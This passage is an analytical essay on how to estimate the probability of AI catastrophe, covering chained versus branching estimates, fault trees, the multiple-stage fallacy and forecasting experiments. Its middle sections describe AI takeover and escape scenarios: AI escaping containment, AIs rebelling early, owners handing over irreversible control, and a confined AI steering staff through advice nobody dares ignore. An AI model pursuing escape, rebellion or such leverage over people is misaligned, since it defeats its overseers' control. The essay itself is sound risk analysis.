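He agreed that AI could be dangerous in many ways if somebody built human-level AI and it improved itself explosively. But he doubted those two conditions, and additional ways for the AI to be dangerous do not make them more likely. He also argued that both conditions are vaguely worded, and that defining them precisely would reveal many further conditions. He wrote the result as P(risks from AI) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ …), but did not specify the conditions or assign them probabilities.

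Kruel's point about shared requirements is correct. His point about definitions is weaker, because a longer description doesn't always describe a less likely event. "Bachelor" and "unmarried adult man" apply to the same people. A vague phrase can also cover several precise ones. "The AI improves itself explosively" is true if it does so by rewriting its software, by designing faster chips or by some method nobody has thought of. Specifying one of these methods produces a less likely claim, but it doesn't make the original claim any less likely.

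One reader tried to supply the missing list and had four conditions after ten minutes. The reader gave each of the first three a probability of at least 98% and said that the fourth was the problem the institute was working on. If each figure assumes the conditions before it hold, the first three together have a probability of at least 94%. Kruel would certainly have disputed the numbers, but a list like this lets people argue about specific conditions and estimates.

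Another reader called Kruel's question "a false dichotomy". Any true-or-false claim that depends on other such claims can be written as an "or" of "ands", or as an "and" of "ors". Mary's shopping trip, for example, is

(money and open) and (hungry or thirsty or needs a coffee machine)

and it is also

(money and open and hungry) or (money and open and thirsty) or (money and open and needs a coffee machine).

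The two lines are true in the same circumstances, so they have the same probability. Likewise, if catastrophe requires all four of the usual stages, humanity survives if any one of them fails. Anyone who objects that catastrophe needs many things to go wrong is therefore also saying that there are many ways to survive.

This reply settles the question in Kruel's title but doesn't remove his worry. The second line mentions money three times, and somebody who estimates its three parts separately can easily forget that all three mention the same money. A third reader made the related point that each route may itself be a conjunction, and so less likely than it sounds.

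### One shared stage and several routes

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that every route to catastrophe needs one shared stage, which has a probability of 0.6. Three routes are possible after that stage, and each has a 0.3 chance of leading to catastrophe, independently of the others.

A critic who considers only one route gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. With all three routes, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe if the shared stage occurs is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. The total is 0.6 × 0.657, or about 0.39, more than twice the critic's figure. A defender who counts all three routes but forgets the shared stage gets 0.657, which is much too high.

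A subtler mistake is to include the shared stage in each route, which gives 0.18 for each, and then combine the three routes as if they were independent. The table compares this calculation with the correct one for different numbers of routes.

| Number of routes | Correct total | Total if the shared stage is treated as separate for each route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 33% |
| 3 | 39% | 45% |
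| 5 | 50% | 63% |
| 10 | 58% | 86% |

The correct total approaches 60% as routes are added but can't exceed it, because no route leads to catastrophe without the shared stage. The mistaken total passes 60% at five routes. A forecaster who thinks the shared stage is unlikely can therefore keep a low estimate even if there are many routes. If the shared stage had a probability of 1%, a thousand routes would not raise the total above 1%.

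Routes that tend to succeed or fail together add less to the total probability. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each route has a 0.5 chance of succeeding if it is hard and a 0.1 chance if it is easy. Each route still has a 0.3 chance on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.875 in the first case and 0.271 in the second, or 0.573 on average. Multiplying by 0.6 gives a total of 34%, instead of the 39% for independent routes. If the three routes always succeeded or failed together, the total would be 18%, the same as for one route.

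In that extreme case the routes share a second requirement that nobody has listed. Kruel's hidden requirements and the statistician's correlation are therefore closely related, and Hanson's doubts about growth would affect Yudkowsky's three reasons for a takeoff in the same way. Correlation can also be negative. If the three routes excluded one another, perhaps because whichever AI came first would prevent the rest, their chances would add up to 0.9, and the total would be 54%.

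### Models with both

Engineers have a standard diagram for this kind of mixture, called a fault tree. The accident goes at the top, with the events that could cause it below. An AND gate means all the events below it have to happen, and an OR gate means one is enough. Analysts have used fault trees to study nuclear power plants and the risk of nuclear war.

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for AI. Their tree requires six things:

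- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody builds a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

The upper part of the tree resembles a critic's list of requirements, but further down it branches into alternative routes. The seed AI could be a general one, a specialist in programming that is worse than people at most other things, a partial copy of the brain, a complete copy or something else. The complete copy has its own requirements, since somebody has to scan a brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run it. Several branches have an "other" box for routes that nobody has identified.

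Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because too many of them were highly uncertain. They were also unsure of some of the gates. They listed four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, such as giving it safe goals and making sure its goals stay the same as it improves. If any one measure is enough for safety, a problem requires all four to fail, which is an AND gate. If safety needs all four, one failure is enough to cause a problem, which is an OR gate. Barrett and Baum drew the gate as "AND/OR?" and suggested giving a probability to each version.

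The choice of gate can matter far more than the inputs. Suppose each of the four measures has an independent 20% chance of failing. With the AND gate, the chance of a problem is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. With the OR gate, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Two people could agree about every measure and still disagree about the chance of a problem by a factor of almost 400. Someone who thought the two gates equally likely would get about 30%.

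Barrett and Baum's text is unclear about one gate. They write that containment fails if limits on the takeoff fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, and then restate this with an "and". The second version makes more sense, because if either precaution works, the AI doesn't gain its advantage. If each precaution had an independent 50% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure would be 25% with the "and" and 75% with the "or".

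They chose to cover only AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent and can dominate the world, so every route in their tree shares those requirements. Kaj Sotala removed some of them. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) had described four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage, more than one of which could happen. Sotala followed it with a chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, and summarised the chapter in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018). Sotala conceded that critics were right to complain about very specific stories with "lots of burdensome details", and offered a range of alternatives instead.

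An AI might not need to be superintelligent, for example. It could do enormous damage if it were good enough at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people, even if it were unremarkable at most other things. It might not need to escape either. Its owners could release it to keep up with competitors, because they trusted it, because they thought it deserved freedom, or because they were dying and had nothing to lose. Or it could remain officially confined but give such consistently good advice that no employee dared to ignore it.

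Sotala combined these alternatives into four example scenarios. In the familiar one, a single AI undergoes an intelligence explosion, escapes and attacks. In another, companies and governments profit from handing more and more decisions to AIs, until they can't take that control back. In a third, many mediocre AIs rebel early despite little hope of success, because each expects a stronger rival to appear if it waits.

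Every scenario is still a conjunction, since each specifies details such as how the AI became capable, how it got free and how many AIs there were. But not all of these details are extra requirements for catastrophe. A catastrophe must involve either one dangerous AI or more than one, so specifying the number doesn't lower the estimate if the forecaster includes both cases. Details lower the estimate only when the forecaster leaves out the alternatives.

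Sotala also defined the outcome more broadly, counting a disaster that kills ten million people as catastrophic. Such a disaster is more likely than human extinction, regardless of the number of routes. Comparing the probability of Sotala's outcome with the probability of a chain that ends in extinction would therefore exaggerate the effect of adding routes.

Several routes can also lead to safety. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* suggested treating the proposed responses to AI as a disjunction of those that might succeed. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) likewise organises the subject around the ways humanity might survive.

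### Which stages every route shares

Of the usual four stages, only the first and the last belong to every route, and both need looser wording than usual.

The second stage, superintelligence, isn't necessary if an AI with a few dangerous skills could cause a catastrophe. Kruel treated explosive self-improvement as a requirement for any risk from AI, so his argument applies to the familiar takeover scenario but not to the gradual one. The third stage isn't necessary either, because the greedy owner Karnofsky imagined could develop superweapons with an obedient AI whose goals were exactly what the owner wanted.

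The fourth stage, that nobody corrects the problem in time, is part of every route almost by definition. The timing matters because in Sotala's scenario of the early rebellions, people contain the AIs only after catastrophic damage. Unlike the 0.6 in the calculation above, the probability of this stage differs from route to route. Engineers might have a good chance of switching off one misbehaving machine in a laboratory but very little chance of reversing a handover that has made everyone richer for twenty years. A forecaster therefore has to estimate this probability separately for each route and can't multiply the whole total by a single figure.

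That leaves the first stage as the one all routes share. No AI catastrophe can happen unless somebody builds an AI capable of causing it, so adding routes can't raise the total probability of catastrophe above the probability that such an AI is built. But this stage is usually worded as "human-level AI", and some of Sotala's routes need less. If a forecaster gives human-level AI a 60% chance this century, then 60% is the limit only for routes that require it. A narrower program that could design a plague might also be built in the 40% of cases where human-level AI is not.

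## Does multiplying stages make the answer too low?

A chained estimate is too low if the forecaster forgets some of the routes to the outcome. In 2016 Yudkowsky argued that people who multiply stages tend to make two other mistakes that also lower the answer, and he called the whole pattern the "multiple-stage fallacy". He had earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people who had learned to distrust detailed stories could use that lesson to make almost anything look improbable.

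### Nate Silver and the 2016 Republican nomination

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on a reference site, lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to pass: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each one, and six halves multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

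By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but bettors on prediction markets put it at 74%, which is equivalent to about 86% for each stage.

Yudkowsky objected to the 25%, but he didn't think a low estimate in August had been crazy. Trump's victory alone is weak evidence about the forecast, because things with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* makes the same point, though its author still thought the estimate seemed way off. The market price is better evidence because it tests the later figures directly. It isn't conclusive, though, because a figure set in August has to average over every way Trump might have survived four stages, including barely, while traders in March knew how he had survived them.

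Silver later blamed the lack of a statistical model. According to Fortune (2016), he said he had turned his "subjective odds" into percentages, and that there was too little history to do better, since the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have even less history to use, because there are no earlier cases.

### Three ways to get too small a number

Yudkowsky's main objection was that people fail to condition on the earlier stages. He suspected that Silver had pictured Trump as he was in August trying to collect delegates in the spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already made it through four stages. Yudkowsky added that even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for a success they have only imagined.

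In a made-up version of the forecast with proper conditioning, Trump has a 10% chance of being a much stronger candidate than he looks. If he is, he has a 95% chance of passing each stage. Otherwise, he has a 45% chance. His overall chance of passing the first stage is then exactly 50%, the figure Silver used. But each success makes it more likely that he is the stronger kind of candidate, so his chance of passing the next stage rises.

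| Stage | Chance of passing it, given success so far | Chance of passing every stage so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 27% |
| 3 | 62% | 17% |
| 4 | 71% | 12% |
| 5 | 79% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 86% | 8.1% |

The result is 8%, five times Silver's estimate. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two stages is 68%, close to the market price. This forecaster would still have thought the nomination very unlikely in August, but would have had roughly the right odds by March.

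A LessWrong reader gave the more extreme case of a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue ones in a row is one in three, because the first bean determines the colour of the rest. Someone who multiplies one third by itself 100 times gets about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

The next mistake is to avoid probabilities near 100%. People tend to choose figures closer to the middle of the scale, and Yudkowsky thought those who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this. If a forecaster never gives any stage more than 80%, the answer for a ten-stage chain can't exceed 11%, whatever the question. Nielsen and his anonymous reader had run into the same problem in 2011. A sceptic who wants a low answer also has a motive to list more stages.

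The third mistake is to ignore other routes to the same outcome. Yudkowsky thought this hadn't mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital gives the example that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to skip the sixth, a fight at the convention. Dropping that stage doubles Silver's estimate to about 3%.

An old joke proof uses this mistake to show that nobody should exist. Your parents had to meet, as did all your grandparents and great-grandparents, and every conception had to combine chromosomes in one particular way, so the product of all those chances is practically zero. That is a fair estimate of the chance that you in particular would be born, but not of the chance that somebody would be alive today, since other couples would have had other children.

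Yudkowsky ended by saying that he had "never used this style of reasoning" and advising others not to use it either. That fits his early writing on AI, but people around him did use the method. Salamon, for example, had multiplied the probabilities of four stages at the institute's conference.

### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky also called an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them, would work for him. He replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

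Kaufman's figures were already conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He also gave a low probability to the simulation being too expensive to run, because a future that could scan and simulate his brain would probably have very cheap computers. He agreed that it is hard to imagine what earlier successes would imply, and took that difficulty as a reason to trust the results less.

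He had also considered reviving the frozen body directly, and put the chance below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the tissue are toxic. He conceded more on the middling figures. The many "other" categories in his first version together gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for reasons he hadn't named, and he corrected this in a later version. As for motive, he had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen a probability above which he would sign up.

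A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Kaufman had probably still not adjusted his later probabilities enough for the earlier steps having succeeded. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that he would be successfully frozen and stay frozen. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make nearly all the later ways to fail less likely. The reader admitted that adjusting about thirty probabilities this way is daunting.

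Another reader complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" leaves it unclear whether the mistake is using stages at all or using them badly. Someone on LessWrong later joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. The chain rule is a theorem, so a critic of a multiple-stage estimate has to identify a wrong probability or a route to the outcome that the stages leave out. Yudkowsky did this much more convincingly for Silver's estimate than for Kaufman's.

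Kaufman thought the method was generally good. He gave the example of a conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, signing up and paying. He said that estimating each step works much better than guessing the final rate. But a business can measure each rate among the people who completed the previous step, so its figures are automatically conditional. Nobody can do that for AI, because the world has not yet gone through the steps.

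Another commenter, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used staged estimates all the time. This is only a recollection, but it counts against the view that nobody should use them. Another reader worried more about overconfidence than about the excessive caution Yudkowsky described. An estimate can have both problems. A forecaster who cautiously gives each of twenty stages 80% ends up with about 1%, which is a confident prediction that the outcome won't happen.

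### Forecasters who differ about everything

In 2023 a LessWrong writer argued that staged estimates are systematically too low, and was 75% confident that this analysis was largely correct. The writer thought people put too much emphasis on routes to catastrophe that the stages leave out, and too little on the links between stages. The evidence came from reviewers of philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on AI takeover, who had given their own figures for its stages. Those who gave a high figure for one stage tended to give high figures for the others, though the writer warned against putting much trust in such a small sample.

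The pattern doesn't show that any one reviewer's answer was too low, because each could have conditioned every stage correctly on the earlier ones. But it matters to a reader who can't tell which reviewer is right. In a made-up example with five stages, one reviewer gives each stage 90%, for a product of 59%, and another gives each stage 10%, for a product of 0.001%. A reader who trusts them equally should average the two products, which gives about 30%. Averaging their figures for each stage before multiplying gives 50% per stage and a product of 3%.

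A simpler argument for the same conclusion appeared alongside this one. Suppose a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, 80% for the next, and then 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% as more conditions are added. The chance of not underestimating any of the six is 8%. This is a poor argument, because a forecaster who is slightly low on one stage and slightly high on another can still get the right total. The 8% is also a product of six estimated probabilities, so the same objection would apply to it.

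### The same mistake with many routes

Listing many routes to a disaster can make an estimate too high, just as listing many requirements can make it too low. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum called this a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy". In a made-up example, ten mutually exclusive routes to a disaster each have a 2% chance, for a total of 20%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 5% for anything gives each route 5% and gets 50%. The writer had rarely seen anyone do this sum explicitly. More often, people say that the case for something is "disjunctive" and leave the reader to imagine a high number.

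The LessWrong dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* directs Yudkowsky's criticism at pessimists about AI. Its pessimist, Doomimir, argues that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI becomes more capable than people, and that its makers can't expect to handle all of them correctly at the first attempt. Simplicia asks why this isn't the multiple-stage fallacy. If the true chance of handling everything is 90%, the chances for the 24 parts must average about 99.6%. Someone who gives each part 95% gets 29% overall, which raises the estimated chance of failure from 10% to 71%.

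Simplicia adds that the same argument would have "proved" image generators impossible, since they have to get hands right, as well as birds, pleasing colours and so on. They exist because the parts of the problem were not independent. Doomimir's only answer is that it's a stupid question. A better answer would be that some of the 24 changes may be independent, and that a single failure by a superintelligence might be fatal, while a picture with a bad hand does no harm. The risk of a fatal failure would raise the standard for success, but the pessimist would still have to show that the problems are independent.

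### Experiments on splitting a question

The best experimental evidence is about estimating quantities. For *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the United States in a year. Some people guessed directly, and others estimated several parts, which the researchers then multiplied. The table shows the typical error for six of the questions. An error of 2 means the answer was double or half the true value.

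| Quantity | Direct guess | Built from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the question improved the answers for five of the six very large quantities but worsened them for three of the four small ones. The researchers had expected this, because people have little feeling for numbers in the millions but can often estimate the smaller numbers that make them up. Splitting did not help with the immigrant question because people were as unsure of each part as of the whole, and their errors in the parts were related.

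MacGregor's review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that multiplication is particularly sensitive to related errors. MacGregor and Armstrong had noted earlier that if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. By the same arithmetic, if four stages are each 20% too low, their product is 59% too low.

None of these people were estimating the probability of a single event, so the results apply to AI only by analogy. They suggest that splitting a question helps most when the answer is an extreme number, and MacGregor and Armstrong mention tiny probabilities as another kind of extreme. That would support Alexander's use of short chains to check a claimed probability of one in a million. The results give little reason to expect a chain to improve on a direct guess when the answer is around 20%, particularly if the forecaster is equally unsure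 of every stage.

In other experiments, Tversky and Koehler (1994, *Support Theory*) found that people judge an event more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen, and less likely when the description lists the alternatives to it.

Doctors, too, assign more probability to a set of possibilities when some of them are listed separately. For *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last an average of 50%. The others saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although these covered the same cases as "none of the above" in the shorter list.

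The longer list may have improved the doctors' answers by reminding them of something they had forgotten. That explanation is less plausible for a second experiment, in which the researchers asked 52 specialists in Tel Aviv about a man with a heart attack and gave each specialist one of four possible outcomes to consider.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
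| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

The man must have exactly one of these outcomes, but the probabilities add up to 164%. When the researchers gave 149 medical students in Toronto only two possibilities, that the man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, their average probabilities for the two added up to 99%. People therefore seem fairly consistent when they judge a yes-or-no question, but inconsistent once one of the two answers is split into several.

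A list that is too short causes the opposite problem. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of things that could go wrong and found that the people hardly noticed when whole branches were missing. Car mechanics, asked why a car might not start, did better than others but still moved only about half as much probability to "other problems" as they should have. Splitting a branch in two also made it seem more important.

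A chain of requirements is also a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, so these experiments suggest that writing one out will lower people's estimates of catastrophe, and that a list of dangerous routes like Sotala's will raise them. The effect isn't guaranteed, because later researchers found that listing only unlikely examples can make an event seem less likely. A forecaster can partly guard against the effect by making a direct guess first, then listing both the routes to disaster and the ways to avoid it.

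### The early chains compared

Yudkowsky's three mistakes give a way to compare the cases from 2009 to 2015.

| Case | Stages covered | Numbers or words | Conditioning | Other routes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Uncertain Future | Human-level AI only | The user's numbers | Treats inputs as independent | Two routes to AI | Chance of AI by each year |
| Salamon, 2009 | AI built, AI deadly, safeguards, effect of current work | Numbers | Yes, as far as the records show | None | 7.7% that current work saves us, which implies a 38% risk |
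| Chalmers | Human-level AI to superintelligence | Words, and one figure for AI by 2100 | Each premise assumes the one before | Several routes to AI | Superintelligence, absent defeaters |
| Goertzel's reconstruction | Takeoff and hostile goals | Words | Reasons overlap | None | Extinction "highly likely" without a proof of safety |
| Nielsen | AI, self-improvement, post-human world | Ranges | Yes | None | 0.2% to 73%, not for catastrophe |
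| Muehlhauser and Salamon | Human-level AI to catastrophe | Words, with a range for AI | Each claim assumes the one before | Several routes to an explosion | No overall probability |
| utilitymonster | Fast takeoff to ruin | Neither | Left to the reader | None | Ruin, if seven premises are true |
| Kruel | Takeoff, then value of a donation | Neither | Correct formula, but premises overlap | None | No figure |
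| Alexander, 2015 | Human-level AI to catastrophe | Survey numbers | Counts one doubt twice | None | 3.5%, but should be 7% |

Only Salamon and Alexander gave enough numbers to calculate a probability of catastrophe. Alexander's double counting fits Yudkowsky's description of the multiple-stage fallacy well. Salamon's numbers imply 38%, which is not small, and she gave two of her stages 80%. Kruel never multiplied anything, though he looks like the motivated sceptic with a long list. The fallacy is therefore mostly a danger for readers who fill in the figures that these writers left out. The low end of Nielsen's range is the clearest exception, since he didn't check whether his three lowest figures were reasonable together.

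### What to do when a stage happens

In Nielsen's chain, A is human-level AI, B is rapid self-improvement and C is the post-human world. His most extreme sceptic gives these probabilities of 10%, 10% and 20%, and his most extreme enthusiast gives each 90%. When a stage happens, the forecaster should raise its probability to 100% and multiply only the rest.

| | Sceptic | Enthusiast | Someone who at first trusts both equally |
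|---|---|---|---|
| Before any stage | 0.2% | 73% | 37% |
| After A | 2% | 81% | 73% |
| After A and B | 20% | 90% | 89% |

After A and B happen, the sceptic's estimate rises a hundredfold, even though the sceptic's view of the later stages hasn't changed. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 365 at the start but only 4.5 after A and B, so most of the disagreement was about events that people can observe before the final stage.

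The last column is a made-up addition to Nielsen's figures, and it shows why the estimates for later stages should usually change once an earlier stage has happened. The enthusiast thought A was nine times as likely as the sceptic did. Once A happens, someone who began by trusting them equally should trust the enthusiast nine times as much, and so adopt most of the enthusiast's confidence about B. The LessWrong writer of 2023 compared this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days. By the fourth day, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even without knowing what the other traders have understood.

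In principle, the 10% for B was already conditional on A. But it averaged over all the ways A could happen, and when A does happen, people learn which way it was. That can lower a later figure as well as raise it. If human-level AI arrived only after a century of slow work, for example, rapid self-improvement would look less likely than before.

Evidence from late 2026 bears on both A and B. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other developers' models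 gave 1.4. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous.

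For A, the answer depends on how human-level AI is defined. Chalmers's standard is a machine as intelligent as an average human. That now looks easy to meet, at least for research at a leading AI company, which an average person could not have sped up. Muehlhauser and Salamon's standard of matching people in virtually every area is harder to meet, and tasks with clear answers are a poor test of it. Under either definition, a sceptic can no longer defend a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2111.

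B requires more than a faster pace, since research could double in speed once and then stay there. METR's estimate shows that the kind of feedback in Yudkowsky's reactor example exists and is already large, but it doesn't show how strong that feedback will become. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

A sceptic could raise the figure for B without assuming that B has happened. Suppose the sceptic thinks a doubling of pace is three times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't. The odds on B then rise from 1:9 to 1:3, which raises its probability from 10% to 25%. With A granted and C left at 20%, the chance of a post-human world is 5%, compared with 2% in the simple calculation.

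Evidence about the early stages can also change the probability of the last of the usual four stages, that nobody corrects the mistake in time. A commenter on the *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* dialogue suggested looking at how developers handle smaller problems. Developers who keep fixing problems only after they appear are less likely to prevent the next one, and those who have prevented every problem so far deserve a little more trust.

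METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) contains a small piece of evidence of this kind. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, the warning came late, though the delay did little harm in this case.
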